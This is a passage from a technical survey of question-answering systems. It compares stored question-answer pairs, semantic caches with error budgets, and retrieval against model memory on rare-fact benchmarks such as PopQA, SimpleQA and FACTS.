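Even with this help, the correct answer was missing from the 50 nearest pairs in 32% of cases. For "what is the name of a group of llamas", the closest stored questions were about what llamas and alpacas "are considered to be" and the scientific name for camels and llamas. None of the top five had the answer "herd". By comparison, Liu and colleagues found the answer somewhere in DPR's top 20 passages for 80.1% of NQ test questions, though a 100-word passage is more likely than a stored answer to contain the right words by accident.

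In the earlier identity for wrong answers, coverage c is about 68% here. RePAQ gets 47% of all questions right, so for roughly 20% of questions the right answer was among the 50 pairs but RePAQ returned a different one. That puts e1, the error rate when the right answer is among the pairs, near 30%. Some of those wrong answers had the wrong level of detail, such as a year where the reference gives a full date.

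TriviaQA is a harder test of guessing questions in advance. RePAQ scores 50.7 on it, or 52.1 when trained on both datasets, against 56.8 for RAG and 67.6 for FiD. The gap is widest in Liu and colleagues' new-entity group, where RePAQ scores 38.4, RAG 47.8 and FiD 66.2. On NQ's new-entity group, RePAQ and RAG were less than a point apart.

The filter probably explains part of this. It answers only 53.1% of TriviaQA's questions correctly, and it discards a good generated pair when it gets the question wrong. TriviaQA's questions also tend to include more specific detail than PAQ's.

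*NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) reports results on a hidden test set built like NQ but labelled later. Some tracks of the contest limited the disk space a system could use. A compact RePAQ with 2.3 million generated pairs answered 33.4% of the questions correctly, measured by exact match, and a tiny one with 40,000 generated pairs answered 26.8%. The best system with no size limit, which read passages, reached 54.0%.

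Under the same 500-megabyte limit, reading passages was at least as accurate as storing answers. A passage-reading system from the company NAVER scored 32.1% on exact match, slightly below the larger store, but human raters judged 42.2% of its answers definitely correct, against 39.4% of the store's. On questions that nobody found ambiguous, the gap was wider, at 49.7% against 42.1%.

The broadband company could run a pipeline like this over its equipment terms. If the generator produced the question "what happens to my router if I move abroad", the store would contain the £40 answer and the customer would get it. But a passage selector trained on past queries might well skip a clause that hardly anyone had asked about. And when the fee rose to £55, someone would have to find every stored paraphrase of the question and correct its answer.

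### Knowing when to stay silent

RePAQ's match score is a good guide to whether its answer is right, so the system can abstain when the score is low. Lewis and colleagues compared this score with FiD's measure of confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. They ranked the NQ test questions by each system's confidence and measured its accuracy on the top-ranked questions.

When each system answered 75% of the questions, RePAQ got 59% of its answers right and FiD 55%. Per 100 questions, that is about 44 right and 31 wrong for RePAQ, and 41 right and 34 wrong for FiD. When they answered only half the questions, RePAQ led by more than ten points. FiD did better only when they had to answer more than 85%. On TriviaQA, where FiD is much stronger overall, RePAQ led only when they answered fewer than half.

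Lewis and colleagues also tried to improve FiD's confidence estimates. They trained a separate model to predict FiD's mistakes from its answer probability and the retrieval scores of its passages. This helped, but when the systems answered only half the questions, FiD still trailed RePAQ by 7 points. Using RePAQ's match score to decide which of FiD's answers to give worked better. This is probably because a FiD model has already answered every PAQ question consistently, so a close match indicates a question that FiD can answer.

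It is less clear how far this advantage carries over to novel queries, because the comparison does not separate repeated questions from new ones. About a third of NQ's test questions repeat a training question, and RePAQ's store includes the training pairs, so many of RePAQ's most confident answers are probably to repeated questions. A high match score could also mislead on a query like the one from the customer who has moved abroad.

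The match score can also be used to choose which questions go to FiD, the slower system. RePAQ answers when its score is above a threshold and passes the question to FiD otherwise. On NQ, with RePAQ answering 57% of the questions, the combined system scored 52.3, compared with 51.4 for FiD alone, and ran 2.1 times as fast. With a lower threshold, RePAQ answered 80% of the questions, and the combined system matched FiD's accuracy while running 4.6 times as fast. On TriviaQA, the combined system passed more questions to FiD and scored 67.3, slightly below FiD's 67.6.

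### Reading stored pairs instead of returning them

Later systems kept the question-answer store but again used a generator to write the answer. Chen and colleagues' QAMAT retrieves 32 pairs and generates an answer from all of them, so it is a form of RAG whose corpus consists of question-answer pairs. It scores 45.5 on NQ, 54.8 on TriviaQA and 43.6 on WebQuestions, compared with 47.6, 50.7 and 37.6 for RePAQ with its reranker. RePAQ's WebQuestions score comes from Chen and colleagues' reimplementation.

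Pairs are short, so QAMAT reads about 1,200 word-pieces per question, while FiD reads 20,000. On the same hardware, QAMAT answers 240 questions a second, compared with FiD's 50. But with fewer than 5 million pairs in its store, QAMAT did no better than a model with no store, apparently because pairs helped too rarely during training for it to learn to use them.

To increase speed further, Wu and colleagues fed the stored pairs as vectors into the middle of a small T5 model. This raised the model's NQ score from 25.8 to 44.3 at about 1,000 questions a second. They also used PAQ for dialogue and paragraph-length answers, where a stored short answer would be of little use.

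A generator can also combine pairs, which RePAQ cannot do. In an example from Chen and colleagues, "Who founded the party which Barack Obama served in?" is answered by combining a stored pair about which party Obama served with another about who founded the Democratic Party in 1828. An extended version, QAMAT+, retrieves once, adds the results to the query and retrieves again. On HotpotQA, it scores 57.6 on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, compared with 47.8 for RePAQ and 62.6 for a system that reads documents. On two-step questions from Musique, a harder set, it scores 29.8, compared with 18.6 for RePAQ and 26.8 for the document reader. Chen and colleagues built these stores from passages supplied with the datasets, a far smaller collection than all of Wikipedia, so the search was easier than it would be in open use.

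In *QA Is the New KR*, Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2022) propose linking PAQ pairs that mention the same person, place or thing. For example, one pair answers "Who was the Roman proponent of hedonism" with Lucretius, and another gives the title of his book on atomism. They estimate that such links yield hundreds of millions of plausible two-step questions that nobody wrote down. They inspected a sample of the combined questions but did not measure how often a system answers them correctly.

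They also compared the pairs with Wikidata, a public database of facts. On TriviaQA, QAMAT scored 53 and a model built on Wikidata facts scored 29. On questions chosen to fit Wikidata, QAMAT scored 61 and the Wikidata model scored 80. But when they put Wikidata facts into QAMAT's design, it scored only 59 on those questions, so most of the 19-point gap came from the model rather than the stored pairs.

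All of these stores come from Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues warn that a question generator needs plenty of clean training data and that other fields, such as biomedicine, may not have it.

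## Semantic caches: reusing stored answers for similar queries

PAQ's pipeline had to predict what people would ask. A semantic cache instead saves the questions users do ask, along with a language model's answers. Each new query goes to the cache first. If it is similar enough to a saved question, the cache returns the saved answer without running the model.

Semantic caches are attractive because they can save time and money. *GPTCache* (Fu and Feng, 2023) describes a widely used open-source cache of the same name and reports that a cached answer takes about 0.3 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds for a reply from ChatGPT. When nothing in the cache is similar enough, the query goes to the model, much as RePAQ could pass a low-scoring question to FiD.

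### A hit, a miss and a false hit

Most semantic caches compare queries by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two embeddings scaled to length 1. Identical texts score 1. A cache might, for example, return a stored answer whenever the score is at least 0.90.

In an example from *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026), a user types "city of baltimore real estate taxes" when the cache already holds an answer for "baltimore city real estate tax". The two queries have a similarity score of 0.981, so the cache returns the stored answer (a hit), and that answer fits the new query.

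Another user types "best workout plan for weight loss", and the nearest stored query is "best workout routine to lose weight". Their similarity score is 0.890, just under the threshold, so this is a miss, and the model writes a new answer, which the cache saves. A human reviewer judged the stored query a correct match, so the model call was unnecessary, but it delayed the user by only a few seconds.

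A third user types "Explain Shortest Job First scheduling", and the store holds an answer to "Explain Round Robin scheduling". These are two different methods for deciding which program a processor runs next, but *Verified Semantic Prompt Caching*, by Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, gives the similarity of the two prompts as above 0.92. The cache returns a good explanation of the wrong method, which is a false hit. A student who doesn't already know the method may not notice.

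Lowering the threshold to 0.89 would let the cache answer the workout query but would not prevent the scheduling error. Raising it to 0.95 might prevent the scheduling error but would send more paraphrases to the model. The scores may come from different embedding models, so they are only loosely comparable. A separate threshold for each stored question could handle both cases.

Separate thresholds do not help when a query that needs a different answer scores at least as high against a stored question as a query that the stored answer fits. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) states formally that every threshold that admits the second query also admits the first. Such pairs are common, and the two router queries described earlier could be an example.

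### One threshold for every entry

GPTCache uses the simplest rule, a fixed threshold. In their first test, Fu and Feng stored 30,000 questions and queried the cache with paraphrases of 1,000 of them, at a threshold of 0.7. The cache returned 876 hits, of which 39 (4.5%) were counted as wrong. To identify the wrong hits, Fu and Feng had ChatGPT rate how similar the query and the stored question were, but they did not compare the answers.

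Every query in that test had a paraphrase in the store, so none was novel. A second test mixed 580 paraphrases with 580 unrelated questions, and the cache had 570 hits, 21 of them wrong. Unrelated questions are easy to recognize as novel because their vectors are far from everything in the store. Fu and Feng also tested a harder case, pairs of related questions that differ in meaning, and none produced a hit. They suspect that the component scoring the similarity had been fine-tuned on the same dataset, in which case the result is weak evidence of how the cache would handle other queries.

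They acknowledge that wrong hits may matter little to an individual user but would be unacceptable in production. Schroeder and colleagues quote a researcher at a car-sharing company who wanted to use a semantic cache but could not deploy it because its false-hit rate was "too high and unpredictable".

A stricter similarity threshold reduces wrong hits but loses most of the cache's benefit. *TweakLLM* (2025) reports tests on pairs of similar questions from Quora. At a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of hits returned an answer that did not fit the query. At 0.97, with one of the two models used to recheck matches, wrong hits fell to 3%, but the cache caught only about a fifth of the paraphrases it could have served.

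### A separate curve for each entry

Schroeder and colleagues' system, vCache, starts from the error rate an operator will accept and learns how similar a query must be. The operator sets a budget δ, for example 1%. Cui and colleagues write the condition for a stream of T queries as

(1/T) · Σ h_t · (1 − c_t) ≤ δ

Here h_t is 1 if query t gets a cached answer and 0 if it goes to the model, and c_t is 1 if the cached answer is correct for that query and 0 otherwise. Only false hits add to the sum, which is divided by the number of all queries, including those the model answers.

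vCache learns from its misses. When a query goes to the model, the system compares the new answer with the one stored under the nearest question, and saves the result as a label: at this similarity, the stored answer was right, or it was wrong. For each stored question it then fits a logistic curve from similarity s to the probability of a correct answer:

Pr(c = 1 | s) = σ(γ(s − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

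The value θ is the similarity at which the stored answer is right half the time, and γ sets how steeply the curve rises. With made-up values of θ = 0.90 and γ = 50, the stored answer is right 92% of the time at a similarity of 0.95 and 98% at 0.98. The round-robin question would need a high θ because questions about other scheduling methods are so similar to it, and the workout question could have a lower one.

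With few labels, the curve is uncertain, so vCache uses a pessimistic estimate of correctness, α. It returns the stored answer with probability δ/(1 − α), or always if that exceeds 1. If δ is 1% and the estimated risk of error, 1 − α, is 5%, vCache returns the stored answer one time in five, and the chance of a false hit is 0.2 × 5% = 1%. The other four times, the model answers and the cache gets another label.

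This keeps each query's chance of a false hit within δ, assuming that the true relationship follows a logistic curve and that queries are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. The second assumption fails if the distribution shifts.

The rule also makes vCache slow to start reusing answers. It never returns an answer from an entry with fewer than four labels, and Cui and colleagues found that 33–64% of its decisions on three shuffled query streams involved such an entry. Its false hits used only 12–55% of the budget.

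That caution suits some novel queries. A question about a new product will probably land near an entry with few labels, so the model will answer it. A familiar question with an added condition gets less protection. By the time a customer asks about returning a router from abroad, the entry "How do I return my router?" may have dozens of labels, nearly all from customers making ordinary returns. The entry's curve takes only the similarity score as input, and that score would be high.

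A better similarity measure might help there. *MVR-cache* (2026) keeps vCache's rule but splits each prompt into segments and compares several vectors instead of one, and reports more hits within the same budget. When Cui and colleagues ran its code on web searches with a 1% budget, MVR-cache answered 3.17% of queries from the cache, only slightly more than the 3.01% for the version of vCache in the same code.

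### One budget for the whole stream

Surplus, Cui and colleagues' system, shares labels among stored questions and uses one budget across the whole stream. When the model's answer confirms that a new query paraphrases a stored one, Surplus puts the two in a cluster, where the new entry can use the other entries' labels. Surplus can therefore return answers from entries that have no labels of their own.

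It then gives each incoming query a risk score and sorts the scores into 48 bins. Queries in the lowest-risk bins get cached answers. Surplus extends caching to further bins only while a cautious estimate of total error stays within three-quarters of the error budget. Near-duplicates use almost none of that budget, which leaves room to serve cached answers for looser paraphrases that vCache would send to the model.

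Once a bin is opened, its queries no longer reach the model, so the cache gets no feedback on whether its answers to them are right. Surplus therefore audits a random 20% of would-be hits by sending them to the model anyway. It serves about four hits for each one it audits, so each wrong answer found in an audit represents about four wrong answers that users received. Cui and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average for queries arriving in any order.

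Surplus continually compares its estimated errors with the error budget earned so far. For example, three-quarters of a 1% budget allows 75 errors over 10,000 queries. If the audits have found 25 wrong answers, the estimated total is 100, and Surplus closes bins until the estimate is back within the allowance.

### Results on five query streams

Cui and colleagues replayed five streams of queries, three of them in random order. The shuffled streams contain, one each, 51,037 chat prompts (some of them paraphrases written by a language model), 36,000 classification prompts and 120,000 web searches from a public log. In the other two, the kind of query changes during the stream. One has 45,000 classification prompts sorted by class, and the other mixes 27,500 queries from several datasets. They tested each stream with budgets of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, for a total of 15 settings. A system holds the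 budget in a setting only if it stays within that budget in every run.

The table gives the percentage of queries answered from the cache at a 1% budget. "Over" means the system exceeded the budget in at least one run. The last two columns cover all 15 settings. The third system sends the first 10% of a stream to the model, uses those labels to choose a threshold and then keeps it fixed.

| Decision rule | Chat prompts | Classification | Web searches | Classification, sorted | Mixed datasets | Settings held | Worst error ÷ budget |
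|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, 0.97 | 65.6 (over) | 15.9 | 23.2 (over) | 16.3 | 0.3 | 9 of 15 | 10.3 |
| Fixed threshold, 0.99 | 32.3 (over) | 14.8 | 8.6 (over) | 14.9 | 0.1 | 10 of 15 | 5.2 |
| Threshold from first 10% | 3.6 | 19.2 | 5.4 | 61.8 (over) | 1.0 | 12 of 15 | 18.0 |
| vCache | 16.4 | 17.4 | 3.5 | 38.9 | 7.6 | 14 of 15 | 1.4 |
| Surplus | 25.5 | 25.5 | 6.9 | 36.4 | 9.5 | 15 of 15 | 0.8 |

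At a threshold of 0.97, the cache answers two-thirds of the chat prompts but almost none of the mixed queries, so a setting that works for one service is a poor guide to what will work for another. Even when Cui and colleagues tuned thresholds on a fifth of each shuffled stream and tested them on the rest, the thresholds exceeded the budget in all nine settings.

On the shuffled streams, Surplus had 40% more hits than vCache, averaged over the three budgets.

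The error budget is a share of all queries, so these error rates understate how often a cached answer is wrong. On web searches with a 1% budget, vCache answered 3.5% of queries from the cache and gave false hits to 0.41%, so about 12% of its hits were wrong. About 10% of Surplus's hits were wrong, and both systems were well within budget. On chat prompts, where reuse is easier, about 0.7% of vCache's hits and 2% of Surplus's were wrong.

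Web search is harder partly because many queries are new. About 30% have no paraphrase anywhere in the stream, so any cached answer returned for them is a false hit. For questions that appear in 20 or more versions, a stored answer fits 96% of the time.

An average error rate also may not show that the errors are concentrated in one group of users. If customers who have moved abroad send 0.5% of a help desk's queries, the cache could answer all of those queries wrongly and still meet a 1% error limit.

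### When the stream changes

Conformal risk control, which sets the threshold on the first 10% of a stream, mathematically guarantees that expected error stays within the budget as long as the order of the queries carries no information. On all three shuffled streams, error stayed within every budget.

In five runs on the sorted classification stream, the same method's final error rate was 11.38–12.53 times the 1% budget. About 12% of all queries, or about one in five cache hits, got a wrong answer. The method stayed within 1% on the shuffled version, which has the same kind of prompts, so the order is the likely cause. The threshold set on the first classes was far too loose for the later ones, and the cache had stopped collecting the labels that would have revealed the mistake.

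vCache keeps collecting labels, and it stayed within the 0.5% and 1% budgets on this stream. At 2% it went over, averaging 1.13 times the budget and reaching 1.43 times in its worst run, its only failure in the 15 settings. Surplus held all three budgets but gave up some hits to do so. At 1%, vCache answered more queries from the cache and was also within budget.

Cui and colleagues then removed parts of Surplus to see what kept it within budget. It stayed within budget on both changing streams when they removed either the ledger or the labels from queries in closed bins. When they removed both, it reached 1.23 times the budget on the sorted stream.

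Sorting by class creates a severe and artificial shift. A help desk is more likely to see a burst of questions after a price rise, mixed in with the usual ones. Published false-hit rates from live services are hard to find, but a test design described by InfoQ is a little closer to a real help desk. It loads a cache with 100 correct answers to banking questions and 300 distractors, then sends it 1,000 variations of customer questions. The distractors make it a test of near misses, whereas Fu and Feng used unrelated questions.

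### Correct according to whom

A cache that learns from its misses treats the model's new answer as the right one. If the new answer and the stored one are both wrong in the same way, the cache labels the stored answer correct. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a study of memory for AI agents, shows how inaccurate these labels can be. It tested a reimplementation of vCache in front of a model that was right only 8–38% of the time. Measured against reference answers, 62–92% of the cache's hits were wrong.

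If a cached answer agrees with the model's new answer, both are right or both are wrong. So if the budget δ holds and the labels are accurate, the whole system's error rate is within δ of the model's own. With a 1% budget, a model that is wrong on 40% of a stream gives a system that is wrong on 39–41% of it.

The labels depend on who decides whether two answers match. In the main experiments, Cui and colleagues used labels supplied with the benchmark. When they had a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, judge the matches on one ordering of the chat prompts, the share answered from the cache at a 1% budget fell from 25.5% in the main test to 4.8% for Surplus, and from 16.4% to 3.0% for vCache. The queries and the budget were the same, but the judge accepted fewer matches.

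The web searches come without answers, so their labels record only whether two queries have the same intent. Human reviewers were stricter than those labels, and by the reviewers' standard, the share of wrong hits on web searches would be above the 10–12% calculated earlier.

### What stands behind the cache

When a query is far from everything stored, the system sends it to the model and returns the model's answer. Köster, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of a whole system of this type in *MemBoost*. They drew 5,000 requests from 768 business questions in the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro, with some questions repeated often. A small model either answered from stored material or passed the question to a larger one.

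Across three levels of repetition, the smallest model scored 37–50% alone and 77–87% in the combined system, close to the larger model's 76–85%. The store reduced calls to the larger model, and the accuracy came from that model's answers. The stream consisted of repeated questions, so the test does not show how well the small model recognises a question that resembles an earlier one without repeating it.

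A cache miss therefore helps the broadband company only if the system behind the cache can find the equipment terms. The cache would save that system's answer whether or not it was right, and could return it to the next customer who asks, even after the fee had changed.

Some caches also use a generator on hits. TweakLLM adapts the stored answer to the new query instead of returning it word for word. *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (Iyengar, Kompella and colleagues, 2025) describes a cache that combines several stored answers. In its example, one user has asked what an application-level denial-of-service attack is, and another has asked how to defend against denial-of-service attacks. A third user asks both questions at once. The two stored answers together cover the new query, so the system can merge them without calling the model that generated them.

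Their rule for a combined hit takes every stored query with a similarity score above a low threshold and counts a hit if those scores add up to more than a higher threshold. This can go wrong when the store holds duplicates. Suppose the thresholds are 0.6 and 1.4, and the store holds two wordings of "What is an application-level denial-of-service attack?", each with a similarity of 0.75 to the combined question. Their sum of 1.5 counts as a hit, although neither stored answer mentions the defences that the combined question also asks about.

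## Questions about rare facts: model memory against retrieval

When a cache holds no suitable answer, the model has to answer from memory or from retrieved documents. In the NanoKnow experiments described earlier, a small model without documents answered only 19.6% of questions correctly, even when the answer was in its pre-training text. One reason may be that many of those facts appeared only a few times in that text. Two studies from 2022 measured how recall changes as facts become rarer, and how much retrieval helps. The models they tested are now old, so this section then gives scores for newer models with and without web search.

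### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated how many pre-training documents were relevant to each question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found such mentions by running entity-recognition software on 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. The counts are rough. Of 300 matched documents the team sampled and read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

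Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that models don't do badly on rare facts simply because the questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full dataset of web text and once after deleting every relevant document for a sample of TriviaQA questions, about 30% of the dataset. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the difference was small on questions that originally had few, where both models did badly. The second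 model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall but does not explain why the drop depended on the number of deleted documents.

Larger models recalled more rare facts, but accuracy improved slowly with size. On NQ questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. By extending that line, the team estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on these questions, though the paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 10^15. Such a long extrapolation from one family of models is a weak forecast for models trained differently. Collecting more text also seemed unpromising, because mostly the same facts were common or rare in all five datasets the team examined.

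Retrieval worked better. Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo, another family of open models, a Wikipedia passage known to contain the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all on rare facts, and questions about rare facts became easier than questions about common ones. They then replaced that passage with the top three paragraphs from BM25, a standard keyword search. The models still answered more accurately than they did from memory at every level of rarity, although BM25 was somewhat less likely to find the answer when the fact was rare, a problem covered in the next section.

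### PopQA: from famous subjects to obscure ones

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured rarity by counting views of the Wikipedia page for the person or thing in the question. This measure doesn't require access to the training text.

Questions in existing datasets such as NQ are mostly about popular subjects, so the team built PopQA, which has about 14,000 questions about subjects of widely varying popularity. They sampled facts from Wikidata in 16 categories, such as a film's director or a person's place of birth, and turned each into a question using a template like "Who was the director of [film]?" The sampling favoured popular subjects, because otherwise nearly all the questions would have been about obscure ones. They marked a response correct if it contained any accepted answer, so a response that named several people could pass.

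Without documents, the best model, a version of GPT-3, answered about 35% of PopQA correctly, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo answered about 25%. On the 4,000 least popular questions, they scored 19% and 16%, and a 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo scored 15%. Most of the benefit of a larger model therefore came on popular subjects. Even those low scores include some guesses, because models can often guess a country from the form of a name, and they tend to answer questions about colour with a common answer such as red.

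The team tested retrieval by adding one Wikipedia paragraph to each question. With paragraphs from Contriever, an embedding-based retriever, GPT-3's accuracy rose by about seven points. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a GPT-Neo model with only 2.7 billion parameters did better with retrieval than GPT-3 did from memory. On questions about the most popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without the paragraph.

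The seven-point gain is the difference between many questions that retrieval fixed and a smaller number that it broke:

| GPT-3's answer | Share of questions | Retrieved paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without retrieval | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with retrieval | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without retrieval | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval made answers worse mostly when it supplied a paragraph about the wrong subject. Asked who directed the film *Black*, GPT-3 correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali from memory. When the retriever supplied a paragraph about an American director called Noel Black, GPT-3 named him instead. It also correctly described Michael Shelley as a singer-songwriter until it received a page about a mathematician of the same name.

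The scoring may slightly exaggerate the harm from retrieval. The accepted answer for the producer of *The Faculty* was Robert Rodriguez. GPT-3 named both Elizabeth Avellan and Rodriguez from memory, which was marked right, but only Avellan with retrieval, which was marked wrong. Retrieval also benefited from luck. GPT-3 was asked which country Pierre is in, meaning the city in South Dakota. It answered France from memory, but a retrieved paragraph about a basketball player called Pierre led it to answer the United States.

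The table also allows a rough calculation that is not in the paper. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer for about 42% of questions. On those, GPT-3 was right about 51% of the time from memory and 84% with the paragraph. On the other 58%, it was right about 22% of the time from memory and 10% with the paragraph. Retrieval raised accuracy by about 33 points when it found the answer and lowered it by about 11 when it did not. At those rates, overall accuracy would be the same with or without retrieval if about a quarter of the paragraphs contained the answer.

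The model can likely answer a question about a famous subject from memory, so a good retrieved paragraph helps less and a bad one is more likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. That would explain why retrieval gave GPT-3 no advantage on popular subjects. A misleading paragraph may also do less harm in systems that supply many passages, since it is only part of what the generator receives.

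### Retrieving only below a popularity threshold

Mallen and colleagues turned this pattern into a rule called Adaptive Retrieval. The system looks up the page views of the subject in the question and retrieves a paragraph only if the number is below a threshold. Each of the 16 categories has its own threshold. The team chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on three-quarters of PopQA, tested them on the remaining quarter, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

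The best version reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated every question alike. In that version, GPT-3 answered popular questions by first writing a background paragraph from memory and then answering from it. Choosing the better of GPT-3's plain answer and its answer with Contriever for every question would score 51%, the total of the first three rows in the table.

Mallen and colleagues report that the rule also cut the cost of running GPT-3 by about half. GPT-3 cost $0.46 per 1,000 questions without documents and about $3 with a retrieved paragraph. With BM25 as the retriever, the rule used documents for only 40% of questions. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less from the rule, because they stored so few facts that retrieving was nearly always better.

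PopQA suits this rule unusually well because every question names one subject with a known number of page views and asks for one of 16 kinds of fact. A real query might ask for an obscure detail about a famous person, and under the rule the model would answer from memory when it is likely to need a document. Dado and colleagues' study used more varied questions and found that the wording alone did not predict the benefit of retrieval, although the study did not use page views.

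### SimpleQA with search off and on

By 2024, NQ and TriviaQA had become too easy for the strongest models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI made difficult on purpose. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored below 50%. Each question has one correct answer that should not change over time. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which distinguishes wrong answers from abstentions, as exact match cannot.

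Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found wrong reference answers and many near-duplicates in SimpleQA, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed questions that shared a source, were too similar or had conflicting answers, and gave numerical answers an acceptable range. They also removed questions whose source websites restrict AI developers' use of their content. This left 1,000 questions, such as how many games Matija Radović played for a university basketball team in the 2017–18 season.

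Haas and colleagues also kept the set difficult. At several steps they preferred questions that three leading models had all answered incorrectly, and at the end they discarded questions that all three got right. A score on SimpleQA Verified therefore measures recall of rare facts that earlier models tended to miss, and probably understates how well models recall rare facts in general.

Haas and colleagues designed the set for models without tools. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes three factual tests that Anthropic ran without search. Controlled comparisons of one current model on the same questions, with and without search, are harder to find.

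The closest comparison for a recent model combines two sources. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page that collects published scores, lists results for OpenAI models with browsing disabled:

| Model, search off | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% |
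| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the first two. This is correct only if Wizwand's "hallucination rate" is a share of all questions, which the page does not specify.

GPT-5-thinking scored 95.1% on SimpleQA with web search, according to *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). At most 4.9% of its responses were wrong, compared with about 40% without search. The two runs may have used different settings or graders, but such differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large. *HALLUHARD* also cites an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. A perfect system would therefore score about 97%, which leaves the test little room to measure further progress with search on.

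That result shows how well search works when the answer is on the web and the question identifies it clearly. Question writers supplied at least two web sources for every SimpleQA question, so the web should contain nearly all the answers. The questions and answers are also public, so a search might sometimes return a copy of the test.

### What a closed-book score leaves out

The SimpleQA table also shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide to recall on unfamiliar questions. O4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini answer similar shares of questions correctly, 24% and 22%. But o4-mini gets 75% wrong and GPT-5-thinking-mini 26%, because GPT-5-thinking-mini declines to answer about half. In the earlier identity for wrong answers, o4-mini has an answering rate g of about 0.99 and an error rate e2 of about 0.76 on the questions it answers. For GPT-5-thinking-mini, g is about 0.48 and e2 is about 0.54.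 Both are lower, which suggests that GPT-5-thinking-mini tends to decline the questions it would have got wrong.

Some models abstain even more often. An unsigned web page, *SimpleQA Failure Analysis*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 35.5% of SimpleQA Verified and got 54.1% of those answers right. That is about 19 right, 16 wrong and 65 unanswered per 100 questions.

SimpleQA's main score is meant to reward both knowledge and restraint in guessing. It is the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so Claude Opus 4 would score about 28. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.6, the highest in Haas and colleagues' tests. Anthropic's net score, described in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage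 of wrong ones. Under that rule, a guess raises the score on average only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Later models answer more questions correctly without search, but they still make many errors. On Anthropic's internal set of hard questions, Claude Mythos Preview was right 60.1% of the time, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6. Another 12.9% of Mythos Preview's answers were unsure and 27% were wrong, for a net score (right minus wrong) of about 33. A newer model is not always clearly better. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gives both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score is slightly lower because the extra answers were wrong a little more often than they were right.

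### Why the FACTS scores do not measure the effect of search

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, reports scores for the same 15 models with and without search. FACTS Parametric tests recall, and FACTS Search gives every model the same web search tool. In the table, wrong answers are all responses that were neither correct nor abstentions, including a few that the grader could not decide.

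| Model | Parametric: right | Wrong | No answer | Search: right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 34.9% | 1.9% | 63.9% | 23.5% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 41.1% | 1.9% | 74.8% | 17.9% | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 55.5% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 9.9% | 16.9% |
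| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 22.5% |

In the table, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 43 points higher on the test with search than on the test without it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores less than one point higher. The two tests use different questions, so these differences combine the effect of search with differences in difficulty.

The 2,104 Parametric questions each ask for a single fact found in Wikipedia, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. They reflect what many users ask about, but Cheng and colleagues chose the least common of these topics and then kept only questions that five open models had all failed to answer from memory.

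Most of the 1,884 Search questions require several steps. One asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*, so the model has to identify the creator, list his films and compare their dates. People wrote 328 of the questions, and software built the rest from Wikipedia and Google's database of facts. The final filter removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search. For two of the four groups of questions, the team also required that a Gemini model had failed the question even with search.

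Rerunning the Search questions with search turned off would not fully solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash would score close to zero because of the filter, and related models would probably do badly too, so the comparison would exaggerate how much search helps them.

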